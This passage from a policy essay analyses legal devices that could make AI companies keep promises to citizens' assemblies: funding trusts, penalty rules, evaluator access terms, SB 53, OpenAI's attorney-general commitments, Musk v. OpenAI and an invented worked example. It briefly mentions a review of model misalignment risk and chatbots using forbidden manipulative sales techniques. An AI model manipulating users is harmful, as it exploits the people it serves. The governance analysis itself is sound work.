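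The Board's money is also running down. In May 2026 its co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had secured the Board's operations through 2028. heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* puts the new funding at $13 million. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that in 2024 Meta pledged at least $30 million a year for three years. At that rate, $13 million would last about five months, so the Board must either have other money left or spend much less.

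The Oversight Board apparently has to spend less. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for the next two years, and told members it might stop paying after 2028. One option under discussion was for the Board's trust to set up a new body that would work for other platforms. For now, the Board has 21 members and recruits new ones itself, and its decisions on individual posts still bind Meta.

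The trust protects money that Meta has already paid in but cannot make Meta pay more. An AI company could improve on this by promising to keep at least three years' costs in the trust. If the balance fell below that level, the non-profit could sue for the difference while it still had enough money to hire lawyers.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI panel

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Previously, OpenAI's board had the power to decide when that had happened. Far more money was at stake here, because parts of the companies' partnership depended on when OpenAI achieved AGI.

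Under the terms Willison quotes, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI arrived, and its cloud service would remain the only one offering API access to OpenAI's models until then. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel's ruling would therefore have moved valuable rights from Microsoft to OpenAI.

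This arrangement looked strong because each company had a commercial reason to watch the other, and neither could decide the question alone. On 27 February 2026, the companies announced that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged.

Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement again and ended the AGI clause. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, explains that OpenAI may now offer all its services through any cloud provider, although Microsoft remains its primary one. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so both sides probably preferred negotiating new terms to waiting for a panel to settle the old ones. The panel had been in the agreement for six months and apparently never had a declaration to verify.

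Abolishing the panel did not breach the contract. The panel had no right to object, and the public had no rights under the agreement. Two companies with opposing interests will enforce a promise only while at least one of them values it, and either may sell its consent to a change. To protect an assembly, the right to enforce the promise must belong to a party that cannot sell its consent, or the contract must have beneficiaries who also have to agree to any change.

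### The Windfall Clause

Directors may hesitate to sign a promise whose cost they can't predict. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, considers an extreme version of this problem. It proposes that AI companies promise to donate a share of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them, such as profits above 1% of world economic output.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that Delaware directors could lawfully make this promise. Corporations may give to charity, and courts generally defer to directors who reasonably believe a gift helps the company. In *Theodora Holding v. Henderson* (1969), the Court of Chancery upheld a gift of about half a million dollars to a foundation and used the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts as a guide to what was reasonable.

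The argument is that a windfall is unlikely when a company signs, so the expected cost is small, while benefits such as goodwill and easier relations with employees and governments can begin immediately. Once the profits arrive, giving away a large share of them would be much harder to justify as good business.

The same reasoning helps a company that wants to obey an assembly. Suppose its directors see a one in ten chance that an assembly will forbid a feature worth $500 million. Signing a contract to obey the ruling then has an expected cost of $50 million, which the directors can weigh against the value of public trust. If they wait until the assembly has voted to forbid the feature, obeying costs the full $500 million. Directors who sign early should therefore include the estimate in their written reasons.

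A company with an enormous windfall would owe far more than any gift a Delaware court has approved, so a hostile stockholder could argue that *Theodora* offers little guidance. A donation formula also leaves nothing for an outsider to decide, so O'Keefe and colleagues' analysis, which supports giving up future money, doesn't settle how far directors may give up their future judgment.

### What evaluators may see and publish

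Contracts can also help the public find out whether a company has kept its promise. In September 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the terms much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but reached the same conclusion.

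Anthropic had gone further the month before, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) sets out the terms for the six METR staff in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The table compares these terms with two of OpenAI's agreements.

| Agreement | What the company may withhold | What the evaluator may do |
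|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Customer data, legally privileged material and most details of model architecture. It may also require redactions in agreed categories, and it decides what falls within them | Publish without Anthropic's approval and disclose what access it really had |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
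| OpenAI and Transluce | Any extra access Transluce requests, non-public information in its report, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Publish which requests OpenAI refused, and give the full report to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee |

The evaluators also have to keep information confidential. METR must keep its other employees out of the six-person team's work so that Anthropic's information doesn't reach other organisations. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for an evaluator's right to describe such limits on its work.

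Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Transluce accepts no payment for the work, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the foundation's safety committee, but the published terms mention no outside arbitrator.

Two METR reports show that formal rights don't predict how much a company will censor. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. The reviewers agreed with the company that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to be dangerous, not because its safeguards were good.

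METR then had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but readers cannot check it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

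An assembly's non-profit should ask for the same right to report redactions and insist that an independent reviewer, not the company, decide whether information is confidential. But even good access only exposes a breach, and none of the published terms obliges either company to act on what the evaluators find.

### How large the sum at stake must be

Suppose a company could gain $500 million by breaking its promise, and the non-profit has a 40% chance of detecting the breach and winning in court. If the company keeps the $500 million either way, breaking the promise becomes unprofitable only when the expected payment is larger than the gain:

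$$0.4 \times S > \$500\text{ million}$$

$$S > \frac{\$500\text{ million}}{0.4} = \$1.25\text{ billion}$$

A contract that charged $500 million would therefore not deter a company that cared only about money, because the company would expect to pay $200 million and keep $300 million. Damage to its reputation would lower the sum needed to deter it, while a delay in payment would raise that sum. If the company paid three years later and could earn 10% a year on the money until then, the sum would have to exceed about $1.66 billion.

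Improving enforcement is often cheaper than increasing the payment. The 40% might be the product of a 50% chance of detecting the breach and an 80% chance of winning the case. If independent testing raised the chance of detection to 90%, the overall chance would rise to 72%, and the necessary payment would fall to $694 million.

A quick court order also helps by limiting what the company gains from a breach. If the $500 million is a year's revenue from a forbidden sales feature, and a lawsuit stops the feature after three months, the company would keep only $125 million.

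| Chance that enforcement succeeds | Sum needed without a court order | Sum needed if an order stops sales after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1.25 billion | $875 million |
| 60% | $833 million | $458 million |
| 80% | $625 million | $250 million |

### Why courts refuse penalties

A court may refuse to enforce a company's promise to pay $1.25 billion for breaking a contract. American contract law aims to compensate the injured party, not to punish the one who broke the contract. The parties can agree in advance on a sum for a breach, called liquidated damages, if the loss is hard to estimate and the sum is reasonable. If the sum is far above any plausible loss, the court treats it as a penalty and awards only the loss that the plaintiff can prove.

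Judges have several reasons for this rule, including that people tend to underestimate the chance that they will break a promise, and that a huge penalty can force them to perform when everyone would be better off if they paid compensation. Critics reply that large companies with good lawyers can look after themselves, and that a company may want to accept a penalty because it makes the promise believable. The critics' argument fits an AI company binding itself to an assembly well, but the rule still applies to that company.

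In *Brazen v. Bell Atlantic* (1997), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a $550 million fee for abandoning a merger, about 2% of Bell Atlantic's market value. But the other company loses money and opportunities when a merger fails, while a non-profit loses almost nothing when a chatbot manipulates somebody else. The $1.25 billion figure is especially vulnerable to challenge because it is based on the company's gain and the odds of enforcement, not on anyone's loss.

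The contract could connect the payment to a real cost by requiring the non-profit to repair the damage. If the company exposed 50 million people to a forbidden sales technique, the non-profit might have to contact them, explain what had happened and help them cancel their purchases. At $6 a person, this would cost $300 million, which would be enough to deter a breach in the last row of the table. A court could judge whether the estimate was reasonable.

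British courts are more flexible. In the joined cases *Cavendish v. Makdessi* and *ParkingEye v. Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a charge is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract performed. It upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the overstay had caused the operator no direct loss. An assembly's non-profit could argue that it has a similar interest in making the company obey. French judges can reduce an obviously excessive penalty, so a company there might still owe a substantial part of it.

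### Escrow, prepaid funding and court orders

Escrow means depositing money with a neutral third party, which releases it when a stated event occurs. A company could deposit $300 million and instruct the escrow agent to pay the non-profit if an independent reviewer finds a breach. The non-profit would then receive the money without suing, and the company would have to sue to get it back. But the rule against penalties still applies, and a court can order the return of a deposit that serves as a penalty.

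It may be safer to reward compliance. The company could pay the $300 million into a purpose trust, which would repay a fifth after each year in which the reviewer found no breach and would have no other obligation to return the money. If the company disobeyed, it would miss a repayment rather than owe damages. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted a similar distinction when it allowed a partnership to withhold payments from former partners who had joined competitors. That decision relied heavily on the freedom Delaware gives partnerships, so a court might not extend it to an AI company.

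Prepaid funding covers assemblies, testing and lawyers, so the company can't escape its promise by letting the non-profit go bankrupt. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic has said that a pooled fund or government should eventually pay evaluators. A similar fund could support assemblies at several companies, provided the companies had no say in how it spent the money.

The strongest remedy is usually an order to perform the contract. Courts grant one when money would be an inadequate substitute, which is easy to argue for a public rule with no market price. The contract should state that a breach would cause irreparable harm, since Delaware judges often give weight to such clauses. When Elon Musk tried to abandon his $44 billion purchase of Twitter in 2022, the company asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to order him to complete it. The court scheduled a trial for three months later, and Musk completed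 the purchase before the trial began.

Judges are more reluctant to supervise a business from day to day. In *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll Stores* (1997), Britain's House of Lords refused to order a supermarket company to keep an unprofitable shop open, even though its lease required it to. An order to train a model until its arguments are fair could raise the same difficulty. An order to switch off a sales feature is much easier to write and check. The contract should therefore require the company to withdraw a product that breaks the assembly's rule until an independent engineer confirms that the company has fixed it.

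A company that disobeys a court order is in contempt of court, and American judges can fine it for every day it continues. The rule against contractual penalties does not limit those fines. If the non-profit can get an order quickly, it doesn't need a contract under which the company must pay $1.25 billion, because the court can keep increasing the fines until the company complies.

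## Enforcement by regulators, attorneys general and private plaintiffs

Fines for contempt help only someone who has a contract to enforce, but AI companies make most of their promises to the public in published policies, not contracts. Holding a company to one of these policies requires a general law on deception, disclosure or charities, which often only a public official may enforce.

### How Anthropic changed its own policy

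Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which pledged not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, was one of the firmest promises any AI company had published. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as "a public commitment".

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic would delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if the model needed better protection against theft than the company could provide, even temporarily. It would also pause the training of equally capable models until its security was good enough.

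The same document let the company escape its commitments in two ways. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could propose changes, and the board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without needing its consent. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency".

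Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Before the rewrite | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The company would pause training or withdraw a model if it could not make the risk acceptable | It promises to delay highly capable models only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it does not |
| Theft of models by governments | Anthropic expected to require protection against this at higher capabilities | It recommends this protection to the whole industry |
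| Models that can automate AI research | The company would make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals | It recommends such a case to the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of non-binding goals |

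Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for its new policy. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Politicians had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards were also probably impossible for one company to achieve, since a RAND report had found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible" for anyone. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

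Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think an honest, weaker policy is better than a strict one the company would not follow, and they note that the old thresholds gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had reached one. But they observe that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Anthropic's reasons may well be sound, but a company that wanted to escape an assembly's decision could give very similar ones. If it had made its promise in a policy like this, it could do so without anyone's permission. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is the ninth version in less than three years and keeps the old procedure for amendments.

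Some revisions have strengthened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve the outside experts who review its risk reports. Other revisions have made the policy easier to comply with. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that in 2024 it finished a set of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. It argued that rushing makes tests worse, which is reasonable, but a company bound by contract would have had to persuade someone else before extending the interval.

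### When a broken promise is deceptive

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

If an AI company announces that it will follow an assembly's rules on AI persuasion, what it does afterward determines whether it has deceived anyone.

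| What the company does | Is it deceptive? |
|---|---|
| It makes the promise while planning to ignore the result | Yes, because it has misrepresented its intentions |
| It says its model follows the rules when the model does not | Yes, if customers care about the rules |
| It announces that it will stop following assemblies next month | Usually not |
| It sells annual subscriptions by advertising the promise, then drops it a month later | Possibly, for customers who have already paid |

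The last row rests on the same idea as the FTC's 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading courses. Gateway had promised not to share its customers' personal information, then rented it to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC objected that Gateway had applied the new policy to information it collected under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

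A company can therefore change what it will do in future more easily than the terms on which customers have already given it something. Anthropic announced its 2026 rewrite and applied it to later decisions, so a deception claim based on the change alone would be weak.

In 2009, the year of its first user vote, Facebook told people that they could limit who saw their information, then in December made some of that information public without asking them. The FTC brought a case over this and other privacy practices. Its final 20-year order, issued in 2012, required Facebook to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings, run a privacy programme, and pay for an outside assessment every two years. A few months later, Facebook abolished user voting, and the FTC does not appear to have objected. Facebook had misled users about their privacy, but it had told them openly how many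 votes they needed and what would happen if they fell short.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order. It also had to create a privacy committee of independent directors, and Mark Zuckerberg had to certify personally that the company was complying. The outside assessments had not prevented the problem. In 2017 PwC, the accounting firm Facebook paid to do the assessments, had found the company's privacy controls effective, although Facebook had known for more than a year that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data.

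The $5 billion penalty was possible only because Facebook was already under an order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Once there is an order, the maximum is about $53,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A company that broke one term of an order for a year might then owe:

$$\$53{,}000 \times 365 = \$19.3\text{ million}$$

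That penalty would not deter a company from using a forbidden sales feature worth $200 million a year. The total would be far larger if the FTC could count each misled customer as a separate violation, so the order's force depends largely on how a court counts violations.

Some state laws on deception go further by letting private people sue. In the late 1990s Nike defended the treatment of workers in its suppliers' factories, and an activist, Marc Kasky, sued the company in California over false statements. The California Supreme Court allowed the case to continue in 2002, holding that Nike's statements about its own conduct were commercial speech. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. By the same reasoning, an AI company's public account of how it treats an assembly's decisions could count as advertising.

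Kasky sued without having lost anything himself, but in 2004 California's voters limited private suits to people who have lost money or property. Someone who paid for a chatbot because an assembly governed it might still be able to sue, but a free user probably could not. California's attorney general does not have to show such a loss and can seek up to $2,500 per violation.

### Why investors' claims usually fail

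Stockholders can sue a company that misleads them about something important. They generally have to show that the company made a false or misleading statement knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. Many cases fail at the start because judges classify the statement as "puffery", too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

In 2010 Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an investigation found that he had violated the company's standards of conduct. Stockholders argued that the company had misled them by publishing and praising its code of ethics. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2017, reasoning that such a code is "inherently aspirational" and that ruling for the stockholders could turn almost any misconduct at a company with an ethics code into a securities fraud case.

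Investors who sue a company do better when it has made claims that can be checked. In 2010 an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy killed 29 people. Massey had told investors that safety came first, and had also published accident rates that the plaintiffs said were false. A judge allowed the case to proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

An AI company that says it "values the public's voice" has therefore promised investors almost nothing. If it reports that it carried out all four of an assembly's decisions by the deadline, it has made a factual claim that could be false. A PBC's charter can require a yearly list of decisions and results, which would consist entirely of such claims.

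The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money. If a company secretly kept a profitable feature that an assembly had banned, its stock might not fall when this became known, unless customers left or regulators acted. Securities law protects investors who paid too much for their shares, and those investors may be content for the company to disobey the public.

Congress protects companies' predictions and plans that come with specific warnings from many of these lawsuits, but that protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. A promise in Anthropic's prospectus would therefore have been somewhat easier to sue over than the same promise in a later report.

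### Safety frameworks under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 comes closest to making companies follow their published policies. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and makes sure that its staff follow the framework.

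A company that fails to follow its own framework can owe a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance or about catastrophic risks from its models, though the law excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. New York is also creating an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers, but only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties.

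A company could use these laws to strengthen a promise to an assembly. Its framework could state that it will not release a model above a certain capability until an assembly has approved the level of catastrophic risk. If it released the model without asking the assembly, it would have failed to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general could sue without proving deception or a contract.

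This works only for some subjects. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Political persuasion falls outside that definition. A company could include rules on it in the framework anyway, but might later argue that the duty to comply covers only the matters the law requires a framework to address.

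Enforcement of an AI company's promise to follow an assembly can also depend on which document contains the promise. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and its scaling policy refers to separate documents for requirements that go further or differ. A promise that appeared only in the scaling policy would probably not count as part of the framework, although a false statement about catastrophic risk in the policy could still break the law.

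Under SB 53, a company may also change its framework without permission, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The drafters could try to protect the assembly's role by adding a clause that bars the company from weakening it without a new assembly's consent. Removing the clause without that consent would arguably violate the framework, though a court might decide that the company's statutory right to change the framework comes first.

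The $1 million penalty is small for a large company, since a feature that earns $200 million a year brings in that much in less than two days. These laws therefore deter such a company mainly through publicity and investigation. They would be much stronger if each day or each affected user counted as a separate violation, but no court appears to have decided how to count violations.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

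State attorneys general have more power over charities than over ordinary companies because they represent the public's interest in charitable property. OpenAI's non-profit parent is a Delaware corporation based in California, so both states' attorneys general could sue to stop its reorganisation.

Two attorneys general had considerable influence over OpenAI's restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with both offices. OpenAI (2026) told a court that the attorneys general had spent more than a year on their review and that it had changed the structure during the negotiations.

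Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection in October 2025, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The terms confirm the foundation's powers over the company's board and model releases. They also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. The foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the chair of its safety committee, did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

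The rule on safety decisions is unusually strong for a PBC, whose directors normally have to balance the mission with profit. If an assembly recommended delaying a dangerous model, OpenAI's directors could not lawfully refuse on the grounds that the delay would cost stockholders money. But they could still refuse if they thought the assembly was wrong about the danger, and the terms don't require them to consult an assembly at all.

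Only the two attorneys general can enforce these commitments directly, and neither appears to have gone to court over them. That could mean that OpenAI has complied or that the officials have raised any concerns privately. The public cannot easily tell which.

OpenAI could offer to add a promise about assemblies to the memorandum. Attorneys general would be better placed to enforce it than most private parties given the same promise, because they can demand documents and do not depend on the company's money. But they could also agree to release the company from it, as they could from any of the present terms. Anthropic is not a charity and no charity controls it, so it could not simply copy this arrangement and would have to make the promise in some other legally enforceable form.

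### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding mission in court. He co-founded the organisation and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit.

Musk began with 26 claims, of which four against OpenAI remained by April 2026. The court had dismissed three others because he had brought them on behalf of the non-profit and lacked standing to do so. Three weeks before the trial, he stopped seeking more than $100 billion for himself and instead asked the court to return the gains to the non-profit, remove Altman from its board, undo the 2025 reorganisation and supervise OpenAI's future products and deals.

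OpenAI objected that California law lets only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general ask a court to remove a non-profit's director. Musk had left the board years before. OpenAI also argued that the supervision he wanted would displace the two attorneys general. These were one side's arguments, but they show how a company can cite a public official's supervision, however quiet, as a reason to keep private plaintiffs out.

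On 18 May a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered questions only about the time limit, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Daily Journal reports that they also found for Microsoft on the same ground.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because his deadline for suing was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer. There appears to be no ruling on an appeal yet.

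The case therefore leaves open whether a donor can enforce an AI company's founding mission, but it shows how hard it is to get an answer. Few plaintiffs will have given as much money as Musk or be able to spend as much on lawyers. He also had a rival AI company, which gave him a reason to sue unrelated to the mission.

The time limit for suing is especially awkward when an organisation changes gradually. OpenAI moved away from its original form in several steps from 2019. A donor who sues after the first step may have little to complain about, while one who waits until the change is obvious may be too late. In November 2024 Musk asked the court to block an early version of the reorganisation, and it refused. He did not try to stop the final version before it took effect, and his own expert on non-profits testified that his concern was with the earlier changes.

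An agreement with an assembly can largely avoid this problem by setting a deadline for every duty. If the company must withdraw a feature by day 60 and has not done so, everyone knows when the breach happened and when the time to sue began to run.

### Checkers built into French and British companies

Under a 2019 French law, a company can call itself a *société à mission* (mission-driven company) if its articles state a purpose and specific social or environmental objectives. A mission committee, separate from the board and including at least one employee, monitors the company's progress on these objectives and can demand any document it needs. An independent auditor reports at least every two years on whether the company is meeting its objectives.

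If the auditor finds that a French *société à mission* is not meeting its social and environmental objectives, the public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to make the company stop using that title. Many more parties can sue than under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, but the only penalty is the loss of the title.

The food company Danone became the first listed *société à mission* in June 2020, with more than 99% of its stockholders' votes in favor. Its chairman and chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, told them they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits. The board removed Faber nine months later, after Danone's shares had done worse than its competitors' and two investment funds had campaigned for a change of leadership.

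Danone kept both its status and its mission committee after Faber's removal, so his removal is not clear proof that the mission was worthless, though many people saw it that way. Faber had also lost support over the company's results and a plan to cut up to 2,000 jobs, which suggests that investors had not punished him only for his ideals. The case does show that a mission committee cannot protect the managers who believe in the mission. Danone's committee could inspect documents and publish its opinion, but it had no vote on who ran the company.

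A French AI company could make obeying an assembly one of its stated objectives and reserve seats on the committee for people the assembly elects. Those members would then have a legal right to see whether the company had carried out the assembly's decisions. The company should have the auditor check each decision soon after its deadline, because a persuasive chatbot could reach millions of people in the two years the law allows between audits.

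Britain's regulator of community interest companies has much stronger powers. These businesses must operate for the benefit of a community, use most of their profits and assets for that purpose, and send the regulator an annual report. The regulator can investigate a company, remove or appoint directors, appoint a manager, or sue in the company's name. A community interest company can become a charity or close down, but it cannot become an ordinary company, so its founders can't quietly abandon the mission as xAI did in Nevada.

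The regulator uses these powers sparingly. It may legally intervene only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in community interest companies, and its small office oversees more than 30,000 of them, mostly local enterprises such as community shops and social care providers. The structure would also suit a leading AI company poorly, because a community interest company can ordinarily pay no more than 35% of its distributable profits as dividends, and few investors would provide tens of billions of dollars on those terms.

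The form would be a much better fit for the non-profit that organises an assembly. If its managers started to favour the AI company that paid them, the regulator could replace them, and nobody would need to sue the AI company.

### Which enforcers to rely on

An enforcer with strong powers may still lack the staff to use them, or may answer to politicians who don't want them used. The FTC has roughly a thousand employees to police most of the American economy. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners. That December, citing the president's AI plan, the commission cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. Such orders are supposed to last for 20 years, but a new administration that dislikes one can evidently end it much sooner.

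State officials are more independent of the president, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The attorneys general of California, Delaware and New York are elected, so voters can punish one who ignores an AI company's broken promise, but they are also exposed to pressure from an industry that spends heavily on campaigns.

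| Enforcer | Strongest power | Main weakness in resources | Political independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Long orders, with penalties for breaking them | Small staff for a very wide remit | Low |
| State attorneys general | Can demand documents and sue for the public | AI competes with all their other work | Independent of the president, but elected |
| Private plaintiffs | Can sue when officials do nothing | Most cannot afford it | High, but they may have private motives |
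| French mission committee and auditor | Access to the company's documents | The company pays them | High, but they depend on the company |
| UK regulator of community interest companies | Can replace directors | Very small office | Moderate, since a government minister appoints the regulator |

Regulators, attorneys general and private plaintiffs also need to know when something has gone wrong. Cohen and Suzor argue that outsiders can challenge AI companies effectively only if they can organise, no single body holds all the power, and they have information from independent sources. An attorney general reading a company's compliance report has no independent way to tell whether the model follows an assembly's rule. The engineer who tests the model should therefore have advance written permission to send the results to regulators as well as to the assembly's non-profit.

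A company that wants people to believe its promise should not rely on any of these enforcers to make it keep that promise, because none of them has to act. They are more useful as a check on the people who hold the company's contract or special share. If the assembly's non-profit is an American charity, the state attorney general can intervene when its managers put the company's interests ahead of the charity's or stop doing their job. Attorney general's offices are familiar with this work, and it does not require them to understand how a language model works.

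## Putting the devices together and testing them: a worked example

Marlow is an invented Delaware public benefit corporation that sells a chatbot. Its shares trade on a stock exchange, and its founders hold 51% of the votes. One feature, which uses what the chatbot has learned about each person to sell them things, earns $200 million a year. Marlow wants to promise that each year an assembly of 150 people chosen by lottery will set its rules for how its AI may try to persuade users. No real company seems to have combined the devices this way, so the tests below are predictions based on the law and on how similar arrangements have worked.

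### The commitment and its parts

The terms apply the drafting choices discussed earlier.

The assembly decides only how Marlow's AI may try to change what users believe, buy or do. It may permit a practice, forbid it or attach conditions, but it may not order Marlow to build anything. The organiser starts work on a new assembly every February, whether or not Marlow asks it to. The assembly votes by the last Sunday in September, and Marlow complies within 60 days. If Marlow misses that deadline, it switches off the disputed practice until an independent engineer confirms that it has complied. If no assembly votes that year, the old rules continue and Marlow may not introduce any new persuasive practice. Marlow need not break the law or do what is technically impossible, and an independent reviewer decides whether either exception applies. In an emergency, Marlow may suspend a rule for up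 to six weeks.

Eight months is tight but realistic. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* recommends at least two months to secure a commitment and design an assembly, another two for the lottery, and at least four full days of deliberation. According to the Bundestag, the German parliament, its members voted in May 2023 to hold a 160-person assembly on food policy. The assembly finished its discussions eight months later, in January 2024, after three weekends and six evenings online.

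Each part of the promise needs a device that suits it.

| Part of the promise | Device | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow may not use a persuasive practice that an assembly has forbidden | Charter clause | Any stockholder |
| Marlow may not repeal the clause or escape it without an assembly's consent | One Class P share, owned by a purpose trust | A professional trustee |
| The organiser runs the assembly, and Marlow publishes the rules, meets the deadlines and allows testing | Service contract | The organiser and a few members whom the assembly elects |
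| The assembly has enough money | Three years' budget in escrow | The escrow agent, who pays the organiser without asking Marlow |
| The public can see whether Marlow complied | Yearly report, with the independent engineer's certificate | Anyone who reads it |

The assembly's rules may run to several pages, and a court might object if the charter included them all. The charter therefore depends only on whether an assembly has forbidden a practice, and the contract contains the duty to publish and follow the full text. The organiser is a non-profit that owns one ordinary share in Marlow, so that it can make the contract as a stockholder under section 122(18).

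### What it would cost

Real assemblies have cost very different amounts per person. *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?*, by the British organiser Involve, gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000 for 50 to 250 people, and national assemblies can cost far more.

| Assembly | Members | Published budget or cost | Per member | For 150 people at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Assembly UK | 108 | £520,000 | £4,800 | £720,000 |
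| Irish assembly on gender equality | 99 | Over €1.5 million | €15,000 | €2.3 million |
| French climate convention | 150 | €5.97 million | €40,000 | €5.97 million |

The British figure comes from Climate Assembly UK's *Budget*, which lists £120,000 from the House of Commons and £200,000 from each of two foundations. The foundations had no say in how the assembly was designed or run, and Marlow should be in the same position. The Irish figure comes from Mc Donagh's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*.

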